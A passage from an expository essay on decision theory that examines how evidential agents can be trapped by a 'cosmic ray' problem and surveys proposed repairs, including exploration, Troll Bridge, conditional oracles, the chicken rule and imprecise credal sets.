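A cosmic ray does not work through the agent's beliefs and desires, so the metatickle leaves the correlation in place, and in fact strengthens it. When an agent is undecided, with q at 0.5, a right turn is no evidence of a ray, because the probability of a ray is 0.001 given either path. As the trapped agent learns that its beliefs and desires lead it left, it becomes surer that it will choose left, and the probability of a ray given a right turn climbs towards 1.

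Soares and Fallenstein also answered Eells, who had claimed that in most cases enough self-knowledge keeps an evidential agent from managing the news. In their counterexample, which works like the termite letter, a researcher who can perfectly predict an artificial agent asks it for money under a rule that makes paying a sign of good news. Self-knowledge would not break the link between paying and good news, because that link comes from the researcher's rule for sending the request.

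Eells's account also left it unclear where deliberation starts and how it proceeds. Brian Skyrms addressed this with a simple model, which Huttegger describes. As the agent deliberates, its credence in each act rises or falls depending on which act currently has the higher evidential value. For Newcomb's problem, Skyrms also assumed that the agent's credence in the million given one-boxing and its credence in the million given two-boxing move closer together as it becomes certain of either choice.

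Deliberation can then get stuck. With the usual sums of money, taking only the opaque box has the higher value as long as the agent's credence in the million is more than 0.001 higher given that choice than given taking both boxes. An undecided agent drifts towards taking only the opaque box, and the difference between the two credences shrinks as it does so. When the difference reaches 0.001, the acts are equally good and the drift stops. If the agent becomes any more certain, taking both boxes looks better and it drifts back, so it stays just short of certainty. Only an agent that was already nearly sure of taking both boxes ends up certain that it will.

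Skyrms's model gives a different pattern for the two paths because the correlation in the cosmic ray problem is weakest when the agent is undecided and strongest when it is certain. Skyrms assumed the reverse for Newcomb's problem. Nothing stops the agent from approaching certainty, so its forecast moves to the extreme on its side of the 0.4% threshold. Evidential deliberation can therefore settle in the bad state and not leave it unaided, but only from a very small range of starting points. *Back to ratificationism?* raises the same general worry about Skyrms's model, that it can lead to a suboptimal outcome when a problem has several resting points of unequal value.

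Eells answered Skyrms by adding an urgency to act, which drives the agent away from indecision. That would not help in the cosmic ray problem, because an undecided agent already ranks the paths correctly.

Huttegger's answer is more promising. Huttegger thinks an agent should keep deliberating as long as its acts are still evidence about the state of the world, even if two acts look equally good. In the model, the conditional credences move towards each other as the agent deliberates, and once they meet they stay equal. An agent facing Newcomb's problem may at first lean towards taking only the opaque box, but the correlation keeps fading, and the agent ends up certain that it will take both boxes.

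If the same process operated in the cosmic ray problem, it would lead even an agent certain it would choose left to prefer going right. The probability of a ray given a right turn would fall from 1 towards the probability given a left turn, and the agent's preference would switch once it dropped below 0.2. But that probability can be below 0.2 only if at least four in five right turns are deliberate. Assuming that deliberation lowers it therefore means assuming that the agent comes to believe it might choose to go right, which is the point in dispute.

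Huttegger claims only that deliberation should remove the correlation when an agent acts with "integrity", meaning that its choice depends solely on its credences, its utilities and the decision rule it accepts. The agent in the cosmic ray problem expects to act with integrity 999 times in 1,000, but when it considers going right, it is considering the one case in which it would not.

David Lewis had already objected that the tickle defence protects only fully rational agents, while a theory of choice should also guide agents whose acts are influenced by more than their beliefs and desires. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of evidential and causal theory, and treat an agent's inability to carry out a theory as a separate matter. This reply is fair for an agent that cannot tell what it wants, but less convincing for one that fully knows its own beliefs and desires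 and also knows that its hardware can fail.

### Whether the case supports causal decision theory

Some evidentialists might deny that going left is a mistake. They defend taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem on the grounds that agents who do so end up richer. By the same reasoning, a trapped agent could point out that in its own past it got 0.4 from left turns and 0 from right turns. But this comparison groups the results by act. When they are grouped by decision, agents that decide to go right average 0.4995 and those that decide to go left average 0.3996. An evidentialist who appeals to results has to say which grouping counts, and only grouping by decision compares agents by what they chose.

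The second grouping matches CDT, whose values are these same two figures whatever the agent expects to do. The values don't change because the agent evaluates an act by cutting the links from its causes, setting the act directly and working out the effects (this is Pearl's method of causal graphs, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it). Cutting those links removes the one from the ray to the right turn, so the right turn is no longer evidence of the ray.

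Other theories also get the case right, including some that remain close to EDT. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test for cases in which EDT may mislead. The agent compares its acts while holding fixed a feature that matters to it and is correlated with its acts but causally independent of them. Here the feature is whether there is a ray. Going right gets 0.5 and going left 0.4 if there is no ray, and both get 0 if there is one. Going right is never worse and sometimes better, so EDT is misleading here. In such cases the paper keeps the evidential formula but has the agent use the same conditional credence for the feature whichever act it considers. If the probability of a ray is r on both paths, going right is worth 0.5(1 − r) and going left 0.4(1 − r), so going right wins for any r below 1.

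The reason for keeping the evidential formula at all is that CDT has counterexamples of its own. One, due to the philosopher Andy Egan, concerns Paul, who can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. To put illustrative numbers on it, let not pressing be worth 0, pressing be worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is. He gives a credence of 0.01 to being a psychopath, and 0.95 given that he presses. Then

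C(press) = 0.99 · 10 + 0.01 · (−100) = 8.9

V(press) = 0.05 · 10 + 0.95 · (−100) = −94.5

Under CDT Paul should press, and most people find that absurd.

Like a right turn in the cosmic ray problem, pressing the button is a sign of something bad that it does not cause. Yet Paul should heed the sign and the agent at the fork should not, because being a psychopath changes what the button does to Paul, whereas a ray does the same harm on either path. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, likewise argues that some cases support CDT and others EDT, so we need a new account. On Kment's account, an option's value depends on how likely a good outcome is in possible situations where the agent takes that option and everything its decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. The decision does not affect whether a ray strikes, so this account also seems to favour going right.

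Rejecting EDT also doesn't commit one to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein mention two other theories, cohesive decision theory and functional decision theory, that agree with EDT about that problem. An agent using functional decision theory asks what would follow if its decision procedure had a given output, much as in Wei Dai's proposal, and so avoids the trap at the fork.

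Soares and Fallenstein do not treat the cosmic ray case as an argument for CDT either. They reject CDT because of how it handles a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent reasons that if the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. So both agents defect, and each gets 1 instead of 2. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that accounts for the logical link between the two copies but ignores the link between a right turn and a ray.

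The evidentialist can also reply that EDT's conditional credences are correct. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* claims that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose expectations about what would happen if it performed an act differ from its expectations conditional on the act. But it acknowledges that EDT agents behave foolishly in another case, called Troll Bridge.

The argument could apply to the two paths as follows. A causal agent begins with the trapped agent's credences, so it thinks a ray is certain if it goes right. Before it deliberates, it pays a tiny fee for a bet that costs 0.05 if it goes right but returns 0.06 if a ray has also struck. When it chooses, its causal probability of a ray is only 0.001, so it accepts a second bet that pays 0.04 if it goes right but costs 0.06 if a ray has also struck. If it goes right, the two bets together lose it 0.01 whether or not there is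 a ray. If it goes left, it still loses the fee.

The bookmaker profits because the agent gave no credence to deliberately going right and then did so. If the agent had correctly predicted that it would choose to go right, its credence in a ray given a right turn would have been 0 instead of 1. That is only 0.001 away from the causal probability, so the bookmaker could have won at most about a thousandth of the sum at stake on the ray.

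## Repairs that keep a single probability distribution

The agent that always goes left gives no credence to going right on purpose. Researchers have proposed several repairs that keep a single probability distribution but stop an agent from ruling out its own acts in this way. They designed these repairs mainly for a simpler problem, in which the agent's credence in an act is exactly zero.

### Acts of credence zero

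The five-and-ten problem described earlier, in which an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, can also trap an evidential agent that relies on ordinary credences instead of searching for proofs. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. Then

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 & takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

and its other credences put no limit on what it may expect from taking the $10. It may expect $10, or nothing, or a fine. If it expects nothing, it takes the $5, just as it was certain it would.

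This trap is much easier to escape than the one in the cosmic ray problem. If the agent knows what each bill is worth and assigns even a one-in-a-billion probability to taking the $10, the ratio is exactly 1, because it gets $10 whenever it takes the $10. In the cosmic ray problem, the agent is trapped even though the ratio is well defined.

An agent that has to learn the payoff of each act may never escape even the simpler trap. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows this for an agent whose credences come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about a program's output. The algorithm works like a betting market whose prices are the probabilities. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the $10, with the bets void if it takes the $5.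 These bets push the estimated payoff of taking the $10 so low that the agent takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing and can place the same bets in the next round. Raising the market's probability that the agent will take the $10 would not break the cycle, because the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes it.

A small nonzero probability also makes conditional estimates less reliable, because dividing by it magnifies any error, as *Musings on Exploration* points out. If P(right) is 0.001, an error of 0.0001 in the numerator of V(right) changes the result by 0.1, the whole difference between the two paths.

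### Forced exploration

The most direct repair is to make the agent try every act by choosing at random with some small probability d, whatever its estimates favour. Logical-inductor decision theory requires a step like this. However small d is, as long as it is above zero, the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem loses money whenever the agent tries the $10, and the agent ends up taking the $10 nearly every time.

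The cosmic ray problem requires more exploration. Suppose the agent intends to go left except when it explores, so its credence in intending to go right is d. Substituting d for q in the earlier threshold formula, we find that going right looks better only if d is more than about four times the chance of a ray, or about 0.4% when that chance is 0.1%.

| d | Exploratory right turns per million choices | Right turns due to rays | V(right) | The agent prefers |
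|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | 0.25 | Left |
| 0.005 | about 5,000 | about 1,000 | 0.417 | Right |

When d is 0.001, the agent collects plenty of evidence about the right path, but half of it comes from occasions when a ray struck. When d is 0.005, the evidence is good enough to change the agent's preference, so it starts going right on purpose. V(right) then rises to almost 0.5, and the agent no longer needs to explore. But the designer must choose d in advance, and the right value depends on the chance of a ray and on how close the two paths are in utility.

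The agent could instead judge each act only by the times it took that act while exploring. Rays are equally likely on exploratory left and right turns, so going right would be worth 0.4995 and going left 0.3996 for any positive d. This amounts to a randomised trial and gives the same values as CDT. An evidentialist who adopts this method no longer judges an act by everything the act is evidence of.

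Even ordinary exploration can change what an evidential agent does in Newcomb's problem. In an example from *Two Major Obstacles*, the agent gets a reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expected it to take the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't foresee the agent's random steps. From those steps, the agent learns that taking the $10 always pays more and never affects the prediction. It then takes the $10 almost every time, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent misses the larger reward.

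Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar case of the same difficulty. An applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished as an anomaly, but an applicant with a settled willingness to steal would not get the job. An agent that explores learns only what happens when it steals unpredictably. If it can tell when it is about to explore, it may also treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

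Random exploration can also be fatal. An agent with a 0.5% chance of trying a deadly act at each choice has less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 choices. *Musings on Exploration* therefore argues that an agent should explore only when it thinks the act is safe enough and expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring. This is sensible advice, but it would not lead the agent that always goes left to try going right. That agent believes that if it goes right, a cosmic ray has struck and its later decisions will be corrupt, so it does not expect to make good use of anything it learns there.

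*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) suggests a way to rely less on conditional estimates without adding random steps. Its agent has several models of how acts lead to utility, and it compares each model's forecast with the utility it expects conditional on choosing that model. It multiplies any discrepancy by the probability of choosing the model, so an unreliable estimate about something improbable has little effect. In a similar check on the two paths, the agent would compare 0.4995, the value of simply setting its act to "right", with the conditional value of 0. Multiplied by 0.001, the discrepancy is about 0.0005, so the agent could keep the higher figure and go right. That figure is the causal value, so the repair works by setting EDT aside for improbable acts.

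### Troll Bridge

Exploration is useful only if the result of taking an action at random is representative of the result of choosing it deliberately. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where this condition fails. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for taking a slower route through a stream. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", meaning any reason other than that crossing is a good idea, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Random exploration counts as a dumb reason.

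Let q be the chance that the agent crosses on purpose and d the chance that it crosses while exploring. Then

V(cross) = 10 · (q − d) / (q + d)

which is above 0 only if q is greater than d. Exploration now does what the ray did in the cosmic ray problem. An agent that crosses only when it explores gets −10 every time, and exploring more often raises the threshold it would have to pass.

An agent that learns purely by trial and error can still do well here if it starts out optimistic, since it will cross on purpose from the beginning. Optimism does not save an agent that also reasons about its own program. In this version the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can reason as follows:

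1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. I then rate crossing below staying, so I will cross only if I am exploring or my logic is inconsistent.
3. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So crossing does lead to −10.

A proof that crossing leads to −10 would make that claim true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove the claim outright. It then stops crossing except when it explores. A logical inductor may cross many times without harm, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it finds the proof and stops.

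*Musings on Exploration* calls Troll Bridge an unfair test because the troll specifically punishes randomised trials, which are among the best ways to learn what an act causes. One can design a similar troll for most methods of exploration, so failing the test does not show that one method is worse than the others. This is a reasonable defence of exploration as a way of learning, but a less convincing defence of the agent's reasoning, because the agent becomes certain that the bridge will explode even though crossing for a good reason would be safe.

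A comment on *Troll Bridge* uses chess to explain what is wrong with this kind of reasoning. A player should work out where a move leads before deciding whether only a mad player would make it. Otherwise she may avoid a good move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because she avoids it. An agent that followed this advice in the cosmic ray problem would go right, but according to the comment, the advice would not be enough to get the agent across the troll's bridge.

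### Conditional oracles

The five-and-ten trap is fragile because an agent can expect nothing from taking the $10 only if it is absolutely certain that it won't take the money. Jessica Taylor's repair therefore accepts a state of belief only if it is the limit of states in which the agent has some doubt about what it will do.

Taylor's agent consults a conditional oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether the agent is more likely to win given that it takes one act or given that it takes another. The agent's behavior depends on the oracle's answers and also helps determine which answers are correct. Because the answers may be partly random, Taylor looks for a probability distribution over oracles that is accurate about itself.

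Any answer about an act of probability zero counts as accurate, so accuracy alone is not enough. Taylor calls a distribution fully mixed if it gives every possible oracle some probability. Every act that the agent would take on some answer then has a positive probability, so the conditional estimates for those acts are well defined. Roughly, she accepts a distribution only if it is the limit of a sequence of fully mixed distributions and also the limit of the correct answers about them. Game theorists use a similar idea, trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, to discard equilibria that depend on the players never making a mistake.

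Taylor proves that an acceptable distribution always exists for a finite set of programs. She also proves that under any acceptable distribution, the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $10 with probability 1. In her version, the agent wins if it takes the $10 and loses if it takes the $5. In any fully mixed distribution the agent has some chance of taking each bill, so the probability of winning is 1 given the $10 and 0 given the $5. Taking the $10 is therefore always the correct answer, and it remains correct in the limit.

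If there is a real chance of a cosmic ray, whether this approach works depends on when the ray strikes. Suppose it strikes after the agent's program has produced its output, and the oracle's estimates are conditional on that output. Taylor's condition then makes the continuity assumption that the evidentialist needed earlier part of the theory. Deciding to go right is worth 0.4995 in the limit, and the agent goes right.

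But if the ray can change the output itself, the program has a chance of about 0.001 of producing "right" whatever the agent believes. No estimate is undefined, so Taylor's condition has nothing to correct. If we add a small chance t that the agent goes right of its own accord, then

V(right) ≈ 0.5 · t / (t + 0.001)

With t at one in a million, V(right) is about 0.0005, and it falls to 0 as t does. Going left therefore passes the test. Only a doubt of more than about 0.4% would change the agent's preference, and Taylor's test concerns doubts that shrink to zero.

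A later correction to the proposal shows that small doubts can also introduce misleading correlations. Suppose one agent can stop the game for a utility of 0 or pass control to a second agent, which chooses between 0.5 and 1. The second agent should choose 1. But if, while some small doubt remains, the first agent is more likely to stop the game when the second chooses 1, the second agent chooses 0.5. The threat of stopping influences its choice even though the probability of stopping is zero in the limit.

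### Acting against a proof

In proof-based (or modal) decision theory, an agent takes the act for which it can prove the best result. For a deterministic agent, this means reasoning about acts that are logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call such suppositions "counterpossibles" in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Counterpossibles are hard to handle because a proof that the agent will not take the $10 immediately yields a proof that taking it would bring $0.

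The usual safeguard is that if the agent can prove that it will not take some act, it takes that act at once. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. It is a form of diagonalisation, which means taking an act because one's own beliefs say that one will not take it. (The infra-Bayesian update produces a similar effect by other means.)

If there were a proof that the agent will not take the $10, the agent would find it and take the $10, making the proof's conclusion false. If the agent's logic is sound, it proves nothing false, so no such proof exists. The agent therefore can't rule out taking the $10 as impossible, and it never has to carry out its threat to take the $10 if it finds such a proof.

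Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* shows that, for a class of simple agents that search for proofs in a known order, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour. *Third-person counterfactuals* notes that a version of modal decision theory without an explicit chicken rule can have too little information about an act it does not take.

The chicken rule guards against certainty, but an agent exposed to cosmic rays can't prove that it will not go right, because a ray might send it there. The rule therefore never applies. It is more useful if the agent reasons about its program's output instead of its movements. One of the evidentialist's earlier replies failed when the agent became certain that its program outputs "left". Under the chicken rule, a proof of that output would make the program output "right", so the agent cannot reach that certainty by sound proof.

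*Troll Bridge* connects the chicken rule to random exploration through two intermediate rules. An agent could take any act to which it gives zero credence, or any act whose credence falls below some small floor. A floor can help in the cosmic ray problem, but right turns caused by rays also count toward it. If the floor is 0.1%, these accidents alone keep the credence in going right high enough that the agent never has to go right on purpose. Since at least four in five right turns must be deliberate, the floor has to be more than about five times the chance of a ray, or 0.5% in this case.

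The chicken rule also has a version of Troll Bridge, in which a failure of logic plays the role of the cosmic ray. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a credence of zero. The same kind of proof convinces the agent that crossing is bad, and it refuses to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion and gain 10 by crossing safely. *Troll Bridge* calls this a catch-22. Dropping the rule would expose the agent to the misleading proofs that the rule was meant to prevent, which are much more common than trolls, but keeping it allows this new misleading proof.

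All three repairs make the agent less predictable to itself. Exploration makes its actions partly random, conditional oracles test its beliefs against nearby beliefs that are less certain, and the chicken rule prevents it from proving what it will choose. This can hurt the agent when someone else is trying to predict it. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects that an agent who sees the million will leave the $1,000 in the other. An agent with a floor on its credences cannot become almost sure that it will leave the $1,000, because the floor would then make it take both boxes. A perfect predictor would foresee this and leave out the million.

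The agent in the cosmic ray problem is already slightly uncertain about what it will do, because a ray could send it either way. More uncertainty will help only if it includes a large enough chance that the agent deliberately chooses to go right, and an agent with a single probability distribution has to assign that chance a specific value.

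## Sets of probabilities and the worst-case rule

In the theory of imprecise probability, an agent may hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Where its evidence does not settle the probability of an event, the set contains distributions that assign the event different probabilities, and the agent commits to none of them. This looks like a promising way out of the cosmic ray problem, because an agent with no definite forecast of its own act cannot be trapped by a bad one. Whether the agent then chooses well depends on how it decides when its distributions disagree and on how it updates them.

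### Credal sets and Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) gives a version with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent can bet on the colour of a marble drawn at random.

The chance of drawing red from the urn is 1/3. The chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the agent has no grounds for picking a figure. Economists call the uncertainty about blue Knightian, after Frank Knight. The agent can represent it with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that together stand for its beliefs. For every b from 0 to 2/3, the set contains the distribution that gives red 1/3, blue b and yellow 2/3 − b.

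A bet f pays f(ω) in state ω, and each distribution p in the set P gives the bet an expected value. The lower expectation is the smallest of these values and the upper expectation is the largest:

E̲(f) = min over p in P of Σ_ω p(ω) · f(ω)

E̅(f) = max over p in P of Σ_ω p(ω) · f(ω)

Four bets on the urn, each paying 1 or nothing, have these values:

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
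|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Every distribution in the set gives blue and yellow a total probability of 2/3, so Bet IV has a definite value even though the probability of each colour varies across the set. Separate ranges for each colour would omit the fixed total, so the agent has to keep track of the whole set.

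Many people prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III. No single distribution can produce both preferences in an agent that maximises expected value, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. An agent that ranks bets by their lower expectations has both preferences. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest instead that people treat the bet as one that somebody could have rigged, which would be sensible outside the laboratory. Some experiments have also found the pattern to be less common than its fame suggests.

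Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) interprets the two expectations as prices. De Cooman's *Imprecise probabilities* defines the lower expectation as the highest price at which the agent would buy the bet, and the upper expectation as the lowest price at which it would sell. The agent would pay nothing for the bet on blue and would want at least 2/3 to sell it, so at a price of 0.3 it neither buys nor sells. An agent with a single distribution would find at least one side of the bet acceptable at any price.

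*A study of imprecise Markov chains* (2014) explains that if a set of probabilities is closed and convex, the lower expectations of all bets contain the same information as the set. A set is convex if it includes every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages to a set never changes a lower expectation, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest value that goes into it.

### Three decision rules

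When every distribution in the set ranks the same act first, the agent can simply choose it. Theorists disagree about what to do otherwise. Write V_p(a) for the expected utility of act a according to distribution p. Three of the best-known rules are:

- **Maximise the lower expectation.** Choose an act for which the smallest V_p(a) is as large as possible. This is the worst-case rule, also known as Γ-maximin.
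- **E-admissibility.** An act is permissible if at least one distribution in the set ranks it first, or joint first, among all the available acts. The rule is Isaac Levi's.
- **Maximality.** An act is permissible unless some single alternative is better according to every distribution in the set.

A case from *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision* (Borchert 2023) separates them. An agent can take an envelope containing $40, a red box or a blue box. The boxes hold $100 in total, but the agent has no idea how the money is divided. If the red box's expected value is m dollars, the blue box's is 100 − m. The credal set includes a distribution for every m from 0 to 100.

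Under the worst-case rule the agent takes the envelope, because each box might be empty. E-admissibility rules out the envelope, because one of the boxes is worth at least $50 whatever m is. Maximality permits all three choices. The envelope beats the red box if m is below 40 and the blue box if m is above 60, so neither box is better than the envelope under every distribution. With only two acts to choose from, E-admissibility and maximality always agree.

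In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler identified the axioms on preference that lead to the worst-case rule. Under the distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, an agent that is indifferent between two acts must like a coin toss between them at least as much as either. In Ellsberg's urn, bets on blue and on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, but an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

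The rule can also be understood as a game against an adversary. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024) studies an agent that chooses repeatedly among several options and learns from the results. Each option has its own credal set, which the agent does not know at the start, and on each round an adversary picks the distribution from the chosen option's set. The agent's benchmark is the best average result it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets. An option's lower expectation is the average result that option guarantees. Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Kosoy's research, also uses the worst-case rule. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces the theory with credal sets before moving to more general objects.

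An agent that follows the worst-case rule can miss a guaranteed profit if it evaluates each bet separately. Adam Elga's best-known objection to imprecise credences involves two bets on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. Each bet alone has a lower expectation of −10, so the agent refuses both, even though accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga argued that no rule for imprecise credences could require an agent to accept at least one of the bets, but later acknowledged that some rules do. The worst-case rule does if the agent compares whole plans, because accepting both bets has a lower expectation of 5 and refusing both has a lower expectation of 0.

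### Imprecise credences about one's own act

The main argument for imprecise credences is that some evidence does not support any particular probability. Borchert calls such evidence unspecific and illustrates it with another example of Elga's. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. An onlooker with only this evidence could not work out how probable it is that the next item will be toothpaste, even with more thought.

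In the cosmic ray problem, the facts of the case do not settle which way the agent will go. A credence of 0.5 in intending to go right might seem neutral, but it would also suit an agent that had watched itself go right in half of 1,000 earlier choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point with two coins, one that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses and one that nobody has tossed. An agent with imprecise credences can assign 0.5 to heads for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second.

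Assigning one's own act the whole range of probabilities is close to Levi's view that a deliberating agent does not predict its choice. But here the act is still a proposition the agent has beliefs about, so an evidential agent can condition on it.

Borchert applies the idea to the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, not to the choice. Suppose the agent has seen the predictor's record in 10,000 cases. That record supports a precise credence in the million given each choice, but not a precise unconditional credence in the million. Similarly, someone can know that one of an urn's three blue balls has a red spot without knowing how many of its other balls do. The evidential values are therefore well defined, but the causal values are not. On Borchert's reading, CDT by itself makes no recommendation in Newcomb's problem, the problem that did most to inspire it. Levi had made essentially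 the same argument in 1975.

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, however likely the agent thinks it is that the million is there, so a causal agent with an imprecise credence should take both boxes under any of the three rules. For an evidential agent, imprecision about its own choice makes no difference, because the evidential values in this problem do not depend on the agent's forecast of what it will choose.

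Imprecision matters more where CDT's recommendations are doubtful. In Egan's case of the button that kills all psychopaths, Borchert points out that the worst-case rule can lead a causal agent not to press. With the utilities used earlier, if Paul's credence in being a psychopath ranges from 0 to 1, the expected utility of pressing ranges from −100 to 10, while that of not pressing is 0.

Borchert also objects to letting an agent's forecast of its own act determine its choice, with an example that resembles the cosmic ray trap. A friendly predictor leaves $100 in a black box if it expects the agent to take that box, and $10 in a silver box if it expects the agent to take the silver one. The other box is empty. The agent has a weakness for shiny things, so it expects to take the silver box, concludes that the $10 is probably there, and takes it. Borchert thinks this reasoning is the fallacy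 "I am likely to do it, so I should" in disguise. Even a causal agent can make this kind of self-fulfilling forecast when its forecast is evidence about the state of the world.

### The two paths with no forecast

The following calculation, which is the author's own, tests whether imprecision solves the cosmic ray problem. As before, q is the agent's credence that it will intend to go right, and a ray reverses the agent's act with probability 0.001. The agent now has a set of distributions, one for each q from 0 to 1.

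To find the evidential value of an act, the agent has to condition on it. The standard rule for credal sets is to condition each distribution separately and keep all the results, dropping only distributions that gave the act zero probability. None drops out here, since a ray gives each path a probability of at least 0.001 whatever q is. As q goes from 0 to 1, V(right) rises from 0 to 0.5 and V(left) falls from 0.4 to 0.

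| | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 (at q = 1) | 0.4 (at q = 0) |
| Go right | 0 (at q = 0) | 0.5 (at q = 1) |

The worst-case rule therefore gives a tie. E-admissibility and maximality permit both acts, because left is better at q = 0 and right is better at q = 1. This is some progress, since an agent with q fixed at 0 has to go left. But an agent using these rules still has no reason to prefer the better path, and if it chooses by flipping a coin, it goes the wrong way half the time.

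The exact tie depends on the utilities. In the hospital version, the lower expectation is 100 − 1,000 = −900 for taking the $100 and 1 − 1,000 = −999 for taking the $1, so under the worst-case rule Eve correctly takes the $100. But she does so for a poor reason. When q covers the whole range, the lower expectation of an act is its utility after a ray has struck, so the rule compares only the two accidents and leaves out what happens the other 999 times in 1,000. If the hospital charged $1,100 to patients who arrived with $100 and still charged the others $1,000, the lower expectations would be −1,000 and −999, and she would take the $1.

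Minimax regret, another rule that Borchert mentions, does better at the fork. The agent works out how far each act could fall short of the other and picks the one with the smaller maximum shortfall. Going right could fall short by 0.4 (at q = 0) and going left by 0.5 (at q = 1), so the agent goes right. But if a strike on the right path were worse by more than a further 0.1, the agent would go left, although an extra loss of 0.1 with probability 0.001 lowers the causal value of going right by only 0.0001.

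Perhaps the trouble is that the agent's set is too wide. Walley regarded sets that cover the whole range as trivial models of complete ignorance, and thought that slightly narrower ones could be useful in practice. Narrowing the set at the fork gives these results under the worst-case rule:

| Range of q | Lower expectation of left | Lower expectation of right | The agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
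| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | Either way |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.200 | 0.250 | Right |
| 0.0001 to 0.99 | 0.364 | 0.045 | Left |

Any range that stops equally short of 0 and 1 favours going right, even if each gap is one in a billion, but a lopsided range can favour going left. The agent now relies on the two endpoints of a range instead of a single forecast, and the facts of the case do not determine these endpoints any better than they determined q.

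An agent that begins with the whole range of credences, from 0 to 1, also cannot narrow it by learning. Suppose it wonders whether it always intends to go right or always intends to go left, and then sees itself go right once. This is 999 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. If the agent's credence in the first hypothesis ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, the new range is about 0.91 to 0.99999. But if it ranged from 0 to 1, it still does, because updating leaves credences of 0 and 1 unchanged and the credences in between still fill the gap. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* calls this inertia, a known defect of updating each distribution separately when the initial set is extremely spread out.

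### Dilation and changes of mind

Another odd effect of separate conditioning is dilation, in which new evidence makes a precise credence imprecise. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, the agent knows nothing about a proposition X. Someone writes the true statement, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin lands with "X" showing.

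Before the toss, every distribution gave heads a probability of 1/2. Now the coin shows heads only if X is true. A distribution that gives X a probability of x therefore has

P(heads | "X" shows) = ½x / [½x + ½(1 − x)] = x

and since x could be anything, the agent's credence in heads spreads out from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If "not X" had been showing, the result would have been 1 − x, which covers the same range. The agent knows in advance that its credence in heads will spread out whatever it sees.

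The Stanford Encyclopedia defends dilation by comparing the credal set to a committee. If its members disagreed about X, they would also disagree about what the coin's landing showed, and none of them would be reasoning badly. Dilation still causes a practical problem. Before the agent looks at the coin, a ticket that costs 0.4 and pays 1 on heads has an expected profit of 0.1. After the agent looks, the lowest expected profit across the credal set is −0.4, so a worst-case agent won't buy the ticket. If it foresaw this, it would pay almost 0.1 to avoid looking. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly speaking, an agent with a single distribution never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses.

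Ellsberg's urn is an even simpler case in which the agent abandons its own plan. Before the draw, it prefers bet IV (blue or yellow) to bet III (red or yellow), because their lower expectations are 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose it then learns that the marble is not yellow. A distribution that gave blue a probability of b now gives red a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + b). Across the set, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Bet III now wins only on red and bet IV only on blue, so their lower expectations are 1/3 and 0, and the agent switches to bet III.

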